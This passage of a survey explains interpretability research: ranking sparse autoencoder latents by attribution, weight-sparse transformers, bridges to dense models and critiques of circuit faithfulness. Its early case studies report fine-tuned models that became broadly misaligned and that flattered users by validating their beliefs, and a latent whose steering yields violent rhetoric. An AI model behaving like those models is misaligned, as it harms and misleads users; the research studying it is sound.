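In this invented example, a user asks about a headache. The good answer recommends rest and the bad one mocks the user. The table covers one token of the prompt and three latents.

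| | Contempt | Medicine | Cruelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value on this prompt, aₜ · dᵢ | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Average value, ā · dᵢ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Slope of the loss, bad answer | −0.4 | −0.1 | −0.9 |
| Slope of the loss, good answer | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.6 |
| Attribution, bad answer | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Attribution, good answer | −0.6 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Δ-attribution | 1.4 | 0 | 0 |

Medicine is furthest from its average, but it helps both answers equally. Cruelty has the steepest slopes, so a small push along it would change the odds most, but it is at its average level here and cannot have contributed. Only contempt has a positive score. If L is the negative logarithm of the answer's probability, resetting contempt to its average should reduce the odds of the bad answer relative to the good one by a factor of e^1.4, or about four.

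### Two case studies

Dupré la Tour and Mossing first used a model that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on inaccurate health information. They collected 35 pairs of misaligned and aligned answers and kept the 100 latents with the highest Δ-attribution. The words that these latents favor include *outrage* for the top latent, *murdering* for the second and *fraudulent* for the fourth. (The numbering is by attribution, so #10 in this list, associated with *pathetic*, is not the toxic persona latent of the earlier ranking.)

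The other case was a model that sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. The researchers had 148 pairs of answers and again kept the top 100 latents.

They then steered with each latent, either subtracting it from the misbehaving model or adding it to a separate, well-behaved one. GPT-5 graded the emergent misalignment answers. For comparison, they repeated the steering with the 100 latents whose activations differed most between the two models. In both cases and both steering directions, more latents from the attribution list changed the behavior, and the average change was larger.

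Dupré la Tour and Mossing did not find this surprising, because attribution, unlike activation differences, selects for an effect on the behavior. They expect the older method to do even worse after broader fine-tuning, which changes many things at once. However, the comparison puts the older method at some disadvantage, because it had 100 candidates to steer with instead of the original 1,000.

The same latent ranked first by Δ-attribution in both cases. It also had the largest effect of any latent on either list in causing each problem, raising misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. (These are presumably percentage points, since the model steered toward misalignment had shown none before steering.) Its direction favors words such as *outrage*, *screaming*, *unacceptable* and *utterly*. The texts that activate it most are long political arguments, and steering with it produces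 aggressive and often violent rhetoric. The researchers named it the "provocative" feature.

It is odd that one latent makes a model both hostile and too agreeable. The latent may represent intensity more than hostility, so that a model steered with it endorses a user's grievance as vehemently as it would attack something else. Alternatively, strong steering may make answers so extreme that a grader marks them as bad under either description. Subtracting the latent while the model answers ordinary questions would help show what the latent normally contributes.

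### What the estimate can miss

The straight-line assumption fails when the slope changes between a latent's current value and its average. Suppose a latent with value x lowers the loss by 2σ(3(x − 1)), where σ is the S-shaped function that levels off at 0 and 1. At x = 4 the curve is almost flat, so the estimated effect of resetting x to an average of 0 is only 0.003, while the real effect is 1.9. The estimate is too low because the gradient measures only the effect of a small change in x, which is almost zero at x = 4. Dupré la Tour and Mossing acknowledge this problem and mention integrated gradients as one remedy. This method averages the slope at several points between the two values, so it needs several backward passes.

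The simple estimate seems to work fairly well for typical interventions. Guo and colleagues tested it in four open models on tasks such as recalling capitals and adding numbers. For ablations of single latents that had any effect, it predicted the right direction 91 to 97% of the time. A linear probe, which uses only the statistical association between activation and output, was right 17 to 35% of the time. The comparison exaggerates the gap a little, because the probe used only the last token and a prediction of no effect counted as wrong. When they steered with a strength equal to the latent's highest observed activation, the estimate still had the right sign in nearly all cases. At five times that strength, it was far off for most latents. Attribution is a reasonable way to choose which latents to test, but it can't replace the steering experiments.

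Attribution also scores latents one at a time, and a model may have several that can substitute for one another. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen describe three latents where suppressing any one of them did little harm to unrelated control tasks, but suppressing all three at the same strength reduced the answers to placeholder text. Attribution could give each of these latents a low score because it scores them separately.

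In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) address this by learning a ranking of components instead of calculating one. At each training step, they choose a random number k, keep roughly the k highest-ranked components active, replace the rest with their values from a different input, and adjust the ranking to preserve the original answer. The ranking therefore depends on how well components work together. On a public benchmark for locating circuits, the method scored 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the next best entry. They also applied it to sparse autoencoder latents in Llama 3.1 8B. But the benchmark uses short, known answers, so it doesn't establish that the method would do better on long answers graded for malice.

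OpenAI's formula has two other limits. First, it projects the activations onto a latent's direction but ignores the encoder, which determines whether the latent is active. With two million directions in a space of far fewer dimensions, an inactive latent can get credit because its direction overlaps with an active one. Second, the formula averages only over the prompt, so a latent that first becomes active halfway through the answer gets no score.

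The method also needs examples of the behavior and prompts on which the model sometimes behaves well. It can help explain a problem that someone has already noticed, but model diffing remains more useful for finding unknown problems because it can rank latents without questions that elicit the behavior.

OpenAI describes the posts on its alignment blog as "informal updates", whereas *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* appeared at ICLR, a peer-reviewed machine learning conference. The later studies of attribution support the choice of method, but they used other models and mostly harmless tasks. The finding of a shared "provocative" latent in particular needs to be replicated in open models.

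## Transformers trained with mostly zero weights, 2025

Researchers use neuron explanations, sparse autoencoders and attribution to interpret models that have already been trained. In November 2025, OpenAI tried training a language model that is easier to interpret from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers in which almost every weight is exactly zero.

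The idea comes from the superposition hypothesis, which holds that an ordinary, dense model squeezes the computations of a much larger sparse network into too few neurons. If so, it might help to train the larger sparse network directly. A neuron in a dense model reads from and writes to every channel of the residual stream (a channel is one of the numbers in the vector). OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the alternative as a network with many more neurons, each with only a few dozen connections. In such a network, spreading a concept over many channels uses up scarce connections, so training should favor keeping each concept in one or a few places.

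Researchers can also build circuits from autoencoder latents, but these circuits may partly reflect the autoencoder rather than the model. In a weight-sparse model, neurons have so few connections that researchers can read them directly from the weights.

Earlier attempts to train more interpretable models, including Wu's at OpenAI in 2023, changed the activation function. Anthropic's 2022 attempt used a function called SoLU, which increased the number of neurons that each responded to a single concept. According to Barez and colleagues, its main limitation was that the normalization step moved the superposition elsewhere instead of removing it.

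### How the sparse models are trained

The models resemble GPT-2. Most have 8 layers, a residual stream with 2,048 channels and a context of 256 tokens. The researchers trained them on Python code written by two OpenAI models, GPT-4-base and GPT-4o-base. About 10 billion tokens are especially simple and repetitive code, and another 25 billion are closer to ordinary Python. The researchers hoped the simpler code would make circuits easier to find in small models, but they did not test this.

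Each training step has two parts:

1. AdamW, a standard training algorithm, updates all the weights, including those that are currently zero.
2. In each weight matrix, the program keeps a fixed number of weights with the largest magnitudes and sets the others to zero.

In an invented example, a matrix has the four weights 0.50, −0.08, 0 and 0, and only two may be nonzero. An update changes them to 0.49, −0.05, 0.01 and 0.06. The program keeps 0.49 and 0.06, so a new connection replaces an old one. Zero weights still receive gradients during training with AdamW, so training can search for good connections as well as good values.

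OpenAI's 2024 autoencoders also kept only the k largest values instead of adding a penalty, but they did this to activations rather than weights. Gao and colleagues also tried a penalty-based method for the weights on a toy language task, where it did slightly worse at every level of sparsity.

A model that starts out sparse trains badly, so the number of nonzero weights, L0, begins at its maximum and falls steadily over the first half of training. For the largest and sparsest models, this reduction had to be spread over 80% of training. The learning rate, which controls the size of the updates, has to rise in proportion to 1/√L0 as L0 falls. Without that adjustment, reducing L0 gradually brought no benefit. The researchers also limited the size of the gradients to keep training stable, and usually left every neuron at least four nonzero weights so that fewer neurons would die.

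In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The limit on nonzero weights also covers biases and token embeddings. If 1 weight in 100 is nonzero, a neuron in a model with 2,048 channels reads from about 20 of them on average.

The models also limit activations, but less strictly than weights. At each point where a layer reads, computes or writes, only the largest quarter of the values by magnitude stay nonzero. Some activation sparsity improved the results, but too much made them worse.

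The model keeps one dense part, a table that adjusts the score of every possible next token based only on the current token. The table's meaning is obvious, and with it the sparse weights do not need to store which tokens often follow each other.

### Measuring interpretability by the size of a circuit

A sparse model is easier to understand only if its individual behaviors also use few parts. To measure this, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways of continuing Python code. In one task, it must close a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it must continue a variable name with *.add* or *+=*, depending on whether the variable is a set or a string. In others, it must choose between one closing bracket and two, or write *in* after *for* and a colon after *while*.

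For each task, the researchers look for the smallest circuit of nodes and edges that can do it. A node is a single neuron, a single channel of an attention head's queries, keys or values, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight that connects two nodes. The simplest MLP circuit is one neuron that reads from one channel and writes to one channel. It has three nodes (the read, the neuron and the write) and two edges (the weights into and out of the neuron). These units are much smaller than the whole attention heads in the Redwood researchers' circuit for indirect object identification.

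To find the circuit, the researchers freeze the model and learn a mask that decides which nodes to keep. Each node i has a number τᵢ, and its activation xᵢ becomes

xᵢ → H(τᵢ)xᵢ + (1 − H(τᵢ))x̄ᵢ

where x̄ᵢ is the node's average activation over the pretraining data, and H is a step function equal to 1 if τᵢ is positive and 0 if it is negative. A node outside the circuit is therefore stuck at its average, i.e. mean-ablated. The mask is the same for every prompt and every token. Training the mask minimizes

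task loss + c × (number of nodes kept)

where c sets the price of a node. A step function has no useful gradient, so the researchers use the gradient of a smooth S-shaped curve in its place.

After training, a search finds the fewest nodes the circuit needs to reach a target loss, usually 0.15. At that loss, the circuit typically gives the correct token a probability of about 86%. The program also rescales the circuit's output scores, because pruned circuits are often over- or underconfident. The researchers were not sure this rescaling is justified in general.

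The procedure is sensitive to its settings, so an automatic tuner runs it 256 times for every combination of model and task. It produced far smaller circuits at every target loss than ranking nodes by a gradient-based estimate of their importance, which is similar to how Dupré la Tour and Mossing ranked GPT-4o's latents.

A model's interpretability score is the geometric mean of the number of edges in its circuits across the tasks. For three circuits with 10, 100 and 1,000 edges, the geometric mean is 100, while the ordinary average is 370. Halving the smallest circuit improves the score as much as halving the largest, so a few hard tasks can't dominate it.

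### Sixteen times smaller circuits

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense one that had the same pretraining loss. The sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller on average, regardless of the target loss. Ablation tests support the claim that the models rely on these circuits, but the circuits' faithfulness is disputed.

The score probably favors sparse models somewhat, because the mask removes nodes but the score counts edges. For example, a dense MLP circuit that keeps 10 reads, 10 neurons and 10 writes has about 200 edges, because nearly every possible connection exists. Many of those edges may not matter for the task, but the mask can't remove them individually. If only 1 weight in 10 were nonzero, a circuit with the same nodes might have 20 edges. The researchers acknowledge that pruning edges directly would be better. That would show how much of the 16-fold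 difference comes from simpler computation and how much from counting weights that the dense model doesn't need. Either way, a circuit with fewer edges is still easier for a person to trace.

Sparsity also reduces capability, which the researchers measure by pretraining loss. If the total number of weights stays the same and more of them are set to zero, the circuits shrink but the model predicts code less well. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights (L0) fixed improved both capability and interpretability. Doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of possible connections, so the fraction that is nonzero falls to about a quarter. The wider model can represent everything the narrower one could, since it has the same number of nonzero weights and more places to put them. Each neuron also has fewer connections.

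This cannot continue forever through width alone. The information needed to specify which of N possible weights are nonzero grows roughly as L0 × log N, so each doubling of the model adds only a little more freedom. A much more capable model will probably need a larger L0 as well. The researchers had not exceeded tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the model interpretable, and Barez and colleagues name training instability and scaling as the method's main limitations. Longer training lowered the pretraining loss but generally made the circuits larger.

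### Tests of single weights

ICML, a peer-reviewed machine learning conference, accepted *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* in 2026. OpenAI released the sparse models and their circuits, so outsiders can examine them, unlike GPT-4's autoencoder.

The weights in circuits for chosen tasks may not be representative of a model's weights as a whole. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, therefore sampled nonzero weights from the MLP layers without choosing a task first. They set one weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and showed those passages to a language model. The language model then wrote up to 100 short Python functions meant to identify where the weight matters, for example by checking whether the previous token is a quotation mark.

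To test a weight's proposed function, the researchers removed the weight everywhere and then restored it only where the function applies. Suppose removing the weight raises the loss by 0.0010 and restoring it in those places removes 0.0008 of the increase, giving the function a recovery of 0.8. If restoring the weight everywhere else removes only 0.0002, the function also passes the opposite test, which guards against descriptions that are too broad. A weight counts as interpretable if its function accounts for at least 75% of the effect, leaves at most 25% to the other places, and applies to no more than half of all tokens. The strictest version requires the average score on ten new text samples to pass reliably.

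| Model | Nonzero weights that pass the strictest test |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model, trained on Python | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model, trained on short stories | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model, trained on short stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 0.4% |

The comparison between Drori's two models, released in 2026, is the fairest because they share an architecture and training data. The test included no similarly matched model for OpenAI's, and Python may be easier to describe than general text. Weights in dense models also tend to have smaller effects, which makes them harder to explain, but Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found the same ranking when they compared weights with effects of similar size.

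Their result supports OpenAI's main idea because it does not depend on the pruning method or the 20 tasks. It also shows how much remains unexplained. About 85% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's model failed the test, and a description that passes shows only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

### Sparse activations instead of sparse weights

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) keeps the weights dense and makes only the activations sparse. The model has 5 layers and was trained on short children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, of which exactly 8 can be active on any token.

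In a detection test similar to EleutherAI's, GPT-4o-mini used descriptions of the sparse model's neurons to identify the passages that activate them. It was right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. The dense model reached that loss with an MLP one eighth as wide. A median of 12 neurons was enough to reproduce the sparse model's prediction on a single prompt.

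Those 12 neurons can't be compared with OpenAI's circuits because they cover one prompt at a time instead of a whole task, and the count leaves out attention. Each neuron also still connects to all 256 channels, so it is easier to see what a neuron responds to than to trace where its input comes from. Gao and colleagues found that weight sparsity allowed more activations to be nonzero before features became polysemantic. The two kinds of sparsity may therefore partly substitute for each other, but results from the small story model don't show whether activation sparsity would still have little downside in a larger one.

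### Why sparse models are expensive

OpenAI's sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more compute than dense models of similar capability, for both training and use. The zero weights don't save as much work as they could in principle, because graphics processors, the chips used to train language models, get most of their speed from circuits that multiply dense blocks of numbers.

A block of 128 by 256 weights has 32,768 entries. If 1 in 1,000 is nonzero, only about 33 affect the result, but the chip still loads and multiplies the whole block. Skipping the zeros requires fetching the scattered weights one by one, which the chip's fast circuits can't do. On an Nvidia H100, the fast circuits perform about 989 trillion operations per second, while the more flexible units perform around 60 trillion. The flexible units are faster for this task when fewer than 1% of weights are nonzero, but using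 them leaves most of the chip's computing capacity unused.

Nvidia's chips have a special mode for matrices in which at least two of every four neighboring weights are zero. It can at most double the speed, which helps little when 999 of every 1,000 weights are zero.

Training is inefficient in other ways too. Any zero weight might become nonzero at the next step, so each step has to calculate updates for all of them. AdamW also stores running averages for every weight, and attempts to store them only for the important ones made the models worse. The models are also still partly dense for at least the first half of training.

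Better software could remove some of this waste, but the researchers do not expect sparse models to catch up with dense ones. Even a chip designed for sparse models would need extra space for wiring, because any weight might connect any input to any output. The researchers conclude that it won't be feasible to train frontier models this way or to use the method to interpret existing ones completely.

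### Bridges to dense models

If people will never use sparse models, their practical value depends on what they reveal about dense models. Sparse and dense models mostly do poorly at predicting the same tokens, and the correlation is about as strong as between two dense models trained from different random starting points. This is only slight evidence that the two are alike, because two models can make the same mistakes for different reasons.

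Gao and colleagues therefore trained a sparse model to follow the computations of a particular dense model. Before each attention layer and each MLP, a bridge connects the two models' residual streams. Its encoder f converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's by multiplying them by a matrix and keeping the values with the largest magnitudes. Its decoder g, a second matrix, converts them back. A bridge is a kind of sparse autoencoder whose latents are the sparse model's activations.

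Besides the ordinary pretraining loss, training uses three others. Let Dᵢ and Sᵢ be the dense and sparse activations at point i. The translation loss measures how well each model's activations predict the other's:

Σᵢ [error(fᵢ(Dᵢ), Sᵢ) + error(gᵢ(Sᵢ), Dᵢ)]

where the error is a normalized squared difference. A translation can have a low error and still lose something that later layers need, as OpenAI had found with GPT-4's autoencoder. The other two losses guard against this by running the two models in combination:

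Σᵢ KL(y, output of the sparse model continued from fᵢ(Dᵢ))

Σᵢ KL(y, output of the dense model continued from gᵢ(Sᵢ))

Here y is the dense model's normal output, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The first combination uses the dense model up to point i and the sparse model after it, and the second does the reverse. A model with 4 layers has 8 attention and MLP parts, so there are 256 ways to choose the dense or sparse version of each, but training covers only those that switch between models once.

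The researchers then tested whether a circuit found in the sparse model could be used to control the dense one. They pruned the sparse model for a task and picked a channel by hand that seemed to represent something relevant. They calculated how much its activation a would have to change to match its value a′ on a contrasting prompt, and used the bridge to apply the corresponding change to the dense model:

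x → x + α(a′ − a)g

where x is the dense model's activation vector, g is the decoder's direction for that channel, and α runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (the full change).

The researchers tried this on two tasks, both with 4-layer models. In the quotation mark task, the chosen channel represents which type of quote opened the string. When they used a prompt with a double-quoted string and moved the channel toward its value for a single-quoted one, the dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote rose steeply.

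The other task depends on the first word of a line. After *while True* the model should write a colon, and after *return True* it should start a new line. One channel in the sparse model is strongly negative on lines that begin with *if*, *while* or *except*, all of which end in a colon. Changing this channel on a *return True* prompt made the dense model more likely to write a colon, but the effect was weaker than for quotes. The researchers interpreted this as a partial edit of the dense model's representation. The rest of the information may be in other channels, or the bridge may have translated this channel less accurately.

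These experiments show that a direction found in the sparse model can have the expected effect in the dense model, but not that the dense model computes the quote type with the same circuit. Training encourages the two models to match at each bridge, but they can still reach the same intermediate result through different steps. The experiments covered only two hand-picked channels in very small models, so the results are preliminary, and the researchers describe them that way.

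### Two proposed routes to larger models

Gao and colleagues propose two ways around the extra compute that sparse models need. The more ambitious is to train a series of interpretable models up to about the capability of GPT-3. If transformers of different sizes learn similar circuits, researchers could use these models to learn what to look for in frontier models. At the current overhead, however, the last model in the series would take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as a dense model of GPT-3's capability, and the researchers would first have to scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, the current limit.

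As a less demanding approach, researchers could train a sparse model with bridges to a frontier model only on a narrow, important set of situations, such as those involving deception or refusals. This could provide evidence for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to use, though it would not explain the whole frontier model. It would work only if the sparse model captured the relevant mechanism, which may be harder to isolate than the one for choosing a quotation mark.

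In its announcement, OpenAI divided the options differently, into extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models and finding more efficient ways to train models for interpretability. Other groups have since worked on the first.

### Sparse circuits from existing models

Sparse Weight Decomposition, a method from Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, needs no second model. It replaces a weight matrix W with the product of two sparse matrices:

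W ≈ AB

Between A and B lies a row of new units. Each unit reads from the inputs for which A has a nonzero weight and writes to the outputs for which B has one. A unit with three nonzero weights in A and two in B has five edges. The program chooses A and B to minimize

average of ‖hW − hAB‖², with at most K nonzero weights in A and B together

where h is the matrix's input on sample text. It improves A while holding B fixed, then B while holding A fixed, and repeats. Researchers can then ablate the new units one at a time, as they would the latents of an autoencoder.

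The method used 16,384 tokens of sample text for one MLP matrix in GPT-2 Small. A transcoder, a network trained to imitate the matrix with sparse latents, used about 2 million tokens to reach a similar accuracy. Yan and colleagues also applied the method to one matrix in Qwen3.5-27B, a much larger model. In both models, circuits built from the new units needed fewer edges than circuits built from transcoder latents.

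The units are far from sparse by OpenAI's standard, though. The GPT-2 matrix has 3,072 inputs and 768 outputs, and the main experiment allowed 768 units to share half as many nonzero weights as the original matrix had, or about 1,500 connections per unit. A fully connected unit would have 3,840, and a neuron in OpenAI's models has a few dozen. A circuit of such units may be smaller than the alternatives but still too large for a person to trace weight by weight.

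Replacing all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small was harder, because the errors add up from layer to layer. The loss on new text was 3.90 at first and fell to 3.44 after the researchers fine-tuned the nonzero weights. A model trained from scratch with sparse weights had a loss of 3.45 after 2.9 billion tokens. The researchers' method used 21 million, less than 1% as many.

This does not show that the decomposition can replace OpenAI's method. Yan and colleagues trained the comparison model themselves. About 32% of its weights were nonzero, instead of 1% or less, it had no activation sparsity, and its training was only 58% complete. The 21 million tokens also exclude GPT-2's original training, although that is reasonable if the goal is to explain an existing model. On two of the four tasks, ablating the comparison model's circuits barely harmed its performance or improved it, so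 those circuits are a poor standard for either method.

Other work simplifies the circuits of an existing model. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 7 billion parameters to use as few attention connections between tokens as possible without exceeding a chosen loss. In the 7-billion-parameter model, 0.44% of the connections remained, and the loss rose only from 2.25 to about 2.29. Circuits for particular tasks had up to 100 times fewer edges. The weights stay dense, so the method simplifies how information moves between tokens but not what the MLPs do with it.

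*Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) concentrates one behavior at a time into a smaller circuit. The procedure removes the least important connections between attention heads and MLPs, then trains a small add-on until the pruned model reproduces the original output. If task accuracy or general language ability falls too far, the procedure restores the connections and tries a smaller cut. Across four behaviors in eight models of up to 4 billion parameters, the circuits were on average 8.1 times smaller than those found by a standard search of the unchanged models. Without training, the same procedure produced larger circuits in 29 of 32 cases, so most of the reduction came from training.

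| | What becomes sparse | Largest model | What happens to the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges | All weights of a second model | 4 layers | Stays the same |
| Sparse Weight Decomposition | Two factors of each weight matrix | 27 billion parameters (one matrix), GPT-2 Small (all layers) | An approximation replaces the chosen matrices |
| Sparse attention | Attention between tokens | 7 billion parameters | Further training changes it |
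| Circuit Condensation | Connections used by one behavior | 4 billion parameters | A trained add-on changes it |

The reductions of 16, 100 and 8.1 times are not comparable. An edge in OpenAI's circuits is a single weight, while an edge in the last two methods connects whole attention heads and MLPs, and one head can contain thousands of unexplained weights.

A circuit found by retraining a model may not explain the original model. For indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, Senthil Kumar compared the condensed circuit with the one Redwood researchers had worked out by hand. The condensed circuit has 24 heads, 17 of which have a role in the published circuit. A circuit of similar accuracy from the unchanged model needed 61 heads, 36 of which had no known role. Retraining therefore seems to have kept much of the original mechanism, at least in this case. Few other behaviors have a published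 circuit for comparison, and nobody knows in advance what the right circuit looks like for deception, the kind of target OpenAI proposed for its less compute-intensive method.

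## What the sparse circuits show, and whether they are faithful

Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits by hand to see whether small circuits are also understandable. They chose tasks that looked simple, used two sparse models, and spent about one researcher-day on each circuit. They removed unnecessary nodes that the pruning program had kept, and tested their descriptions of the remaining nodes by changing the activations.

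### Closing a string

The circuit for the quotation mark task has 12 nodes and 9 edges. The model reads an opening parenthesis and quote as a single token, so in code such as *print("hello* the circuit has to remember which of two tokens, *("* or *('*, opened the string. It works in two steps:

1. In the first MLP layer, a quote detector neuron is positive on both opening tokens. A quote-type classifier neuron is positive on *("* and negative on *('*.
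2. Ten layers later, an attention head uses the detector as its key and the classifier as its value. Its query at the last token is a positive constant, so the head attends to the opening quote and copies the quote's type to the end of the text. This raises the score of the matching closing token.

In this invented example, the query is 5:

| | print | (" | hello |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key, from the quote detector | 0 | 1 | 0 |
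| Value, from the type classifier | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Query × key | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Attention weight | 0.007 | 0.987 | 0.007 |

The head copies 0.987 × 1, or about 0.99, to the last token. If the string opens with *('*, the attention weights stay the same but the value is −1, so the head copies about −0.99 and the model closes the string with a single quote.

The researchers also tested parts of this account on ordinary Python code. When they replaced the head's query with a constant everywhere, the model's loss rose by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they set the query to zero. The constant therefore preserves about 82% of what the query contributes. One node the head writes to is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere. The researchers picked this node as a good example, and other nodes in the circuit also respond to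 unrelated things.

### Counting brackets

Another circuit decides whether a list should end with one closing bracket or two. An attention head in layer 2 has a value that is high on opening brackets and so works as a bracket detector. The head's query is almost zero and its keys are constant, so it gives every token the same weight. With n tokens in the context, it computes

depth = (sum of the bracket detector over all tokens) / n

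A head in layer 4 turns this average into a yes-or-no decision. It uses the depth as its query and has an attention sink, a learned constant that competes with the tokens for attention but adds nothing to the output. When the depth is low, nearly all the attention goes to the sink, but when the depth is high, the attention goes to the tokens and the head writes a signal for two closing brackets.

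For example, suppose the detector is 1 on each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, a token's attention score is 100 × depth, and the sink's score is 15. With only one token competing against the sink, the token's attention weight is

1 / (1 + e^(15 − 100 × depth))

This is 0.7% at a depth of 0.10 and 99.3% at a depth of 0.20, so the head switches at around 0.15. The calculation gives these results:

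| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Depth | Closing brackets predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One (correct) |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two (correct) |
| Longer nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | One (wrong) |
| Flat list after a comment with an unmatched bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | Two (wrong) |

The longer nested list gets the same depth value as the short flat one because ten extra tokens without a bracket halve the average. With these numbers, any nested list with two opening brackets fails once it reaches 14 tokens.

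Gao and colleagues used the circuit to predict two kinds of mistake, then produced both. A code comment with unmatched brackets made the model close a flat list with two brackets, and long nested lists made it close them with only one. The second mistake also occurred in the unpruned model, and it closely tracked the strength of the depth signal.

The researchers' diagram of this circuit, with 7 nodes and 4 edges, omits attention channels in layer 3 that amplify the depth signal and neurons in layer 7 that help produce the final scores. They rescaled two of the remaining nodes to compensate, but warn that rescaling can hide superposition if used freely. To check that layer 3 was mostly redundant for the depth signal, they replaced its contribution with a linear function of layer 2's. This raised loss on ordinary code by 0.0007 per token, compared with 0.004 when they removed the contribution.

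### Tracking a variable's type

The remaining circuit chooses between *.add* and *+=* in code that begins with either *current = set()* or *current = ""*. A head in layer 4 copies the name *current* onto the *set()* or *""* token. When the name appears again, a head in layer 6 uses it as a query to find that token and copies the value's type from there.

The researchers would eventually like to find circuits by reading the weights, without first choosing a task. This should be easier if the parts of a circuit have few connections to the rest of the network, so they counted all of these connections:

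| Circuit | Parts counted | Edges to the rest of the network | Confidence in the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | 2 neurons, 2 attention channels | 41, of which the circuit uses 9 | Confident |
| Counting brackets | 6 channels | 283, plus 1,217 for the parts left out | Reasonably confident |
| Variable type | 7 attention channels | 100 | They "believe" it |

The researchers were optimistic about finding the string circuit this way, but thought the other two would be hard to find. So even these sparse models contain circuits that a researcher would probably not recognize without knowing the task.

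### Sufficiency and necessity

A circuit is sufficient if it can do the task with the rest of the network ablated, and necessary if the network can't do the task without it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) measures sufficiency with a ratio that it calls faithfulness:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is a score on the task, M is the full model, C is the circuit alone and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. The ratio is 1 for a perfect circuit. The ratio for necessity replaces m(C) with the score of the model without the circuit, and should be 0. If the full model is right 95% of the time, the circuit alone 92%, the model without the circuit 55% and the fully ablated model 50%, the first ratio is 0.93 and the second is 0.11.

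Gao and colleagues reported losses instead of these ratios, but they ran both tests. Their circuits were sufficient under mean ablation, partly because the pruning program searches for nodes that reach a target loss. Removing only the circuit's few nodes from the full model severely damaged its performance. This is more independent evidence, because the pruning program did not optimize for it.

Neither test shows whether the nodes play the same role in the full model as in the circuit. A node could be necessary in the full model for one reason and useful in the pruned model for another. The mistakes on long lists are better evidence, because the researchers predicted them from the proposed mechanism and then observed them in the unablated model.

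Long lists caused the same mistake in dense models of similar capability. This could mean that these models average over brackets too, but other ways of tracking nesting might also get worse as lists grow longer.

### Drori's replication

In early 2026, Drori repeated the work as part of the Anthropic Fellows Program. Drori's *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* questions whether the circuits match the models' real computations. Earlier research had found that masks similar to OpenAI's could get good results on image tasks even from networks with random weights. Pruning might therefore create a working circuit that the original model never used.

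Drori trained one dense and three sparse models, each with two layers, on 2 billion tokens of simple stories. The tasks were choosing *he* or *she* to match a name, choosing *him* or *her* in a simplified version of indirect object identification, and choosing a period or a question mark to end a sentence.

OpenAI's main result mostly held up in Drori's tests. On the two pronoun tasks, all three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same loss. On the punctuation task, only two did, and by a smaller margin. Drori counted nodes rather than edges, so the sparse models' advantage does not come only from OpenAI counting edges. The circuits also looked interpretable.

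However, Drori found four ways in which a pruned circuit can fail to represent the original model.

**Pruning can find a circuit for a nonsensical task.** Drori changed the pronoun task so that the correct next word was *when* after a female name and *is* after a male one, as in *when rita went to the woods, when*. The model had no reason to learn this rule, but pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it more than 95% of the time. The ordinary pronoun task needed only about 10 nodes for a similar loss. Even so, finding a small circuit with a low loss does not prove that the model contains the mechanism.

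A pruned circuit can leave out attention that the original model uses. In the original model, one head attends strongly from the last token to the name. The pruned circuit keeps none of that head's queries or keys, so the head attends equally to every token. The circuit still works because the remaining value nodes are active almost only on names. Someone who studied this circuit would miss how the original model finds the name.

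**Pruning can change what a node means.** One node in a *him*-or-*her* circuit is negative on female names after pruning, but in the original model it is positive on male names. Another node detects questions in the pruned circuit, but in the original model, its activation at the end of a sentence does not predict whether the sentence was a question.

**A pruned circuit can generalize differently from the full model.** In *when leo went to the shop, mia urged*, the next word should be *him*, referring to Leo. Drori pruned only on prompts in which the two names had different genders. A circuit can solve these by choosing the pronoun that matches the first name's gender or the one opposite to the second name's gender. When both names have the same gender, the first rule still works but the second always fails.

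The original model must have been using something like the first rule, since it was right 81% of the time on same-gender prompts and 89% on the others. Drori ran the pruning program 100 times with the same settings but different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts, which means they followed the wrong rule, and a researcher could not have detected this from their training loss. The explanation a researcher obtains can therefore depend on chance.

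### A possible cause in the normalization step

Drori identified one way a pruned circuit can gain an unfair advantage. A transformer rescales the residual stream vector to a standard size before converting it into scores for the next token. Suppose five nodes each push a vector of length 10 by 0.4 toward the correct answer. The total push is 2, or 0.2 after dividing by the length. If pruning keeps only one of these nodes and shrinks the vector to length 1, the push after rescaling is 0.4, twice what all five nodes produced before pruning.

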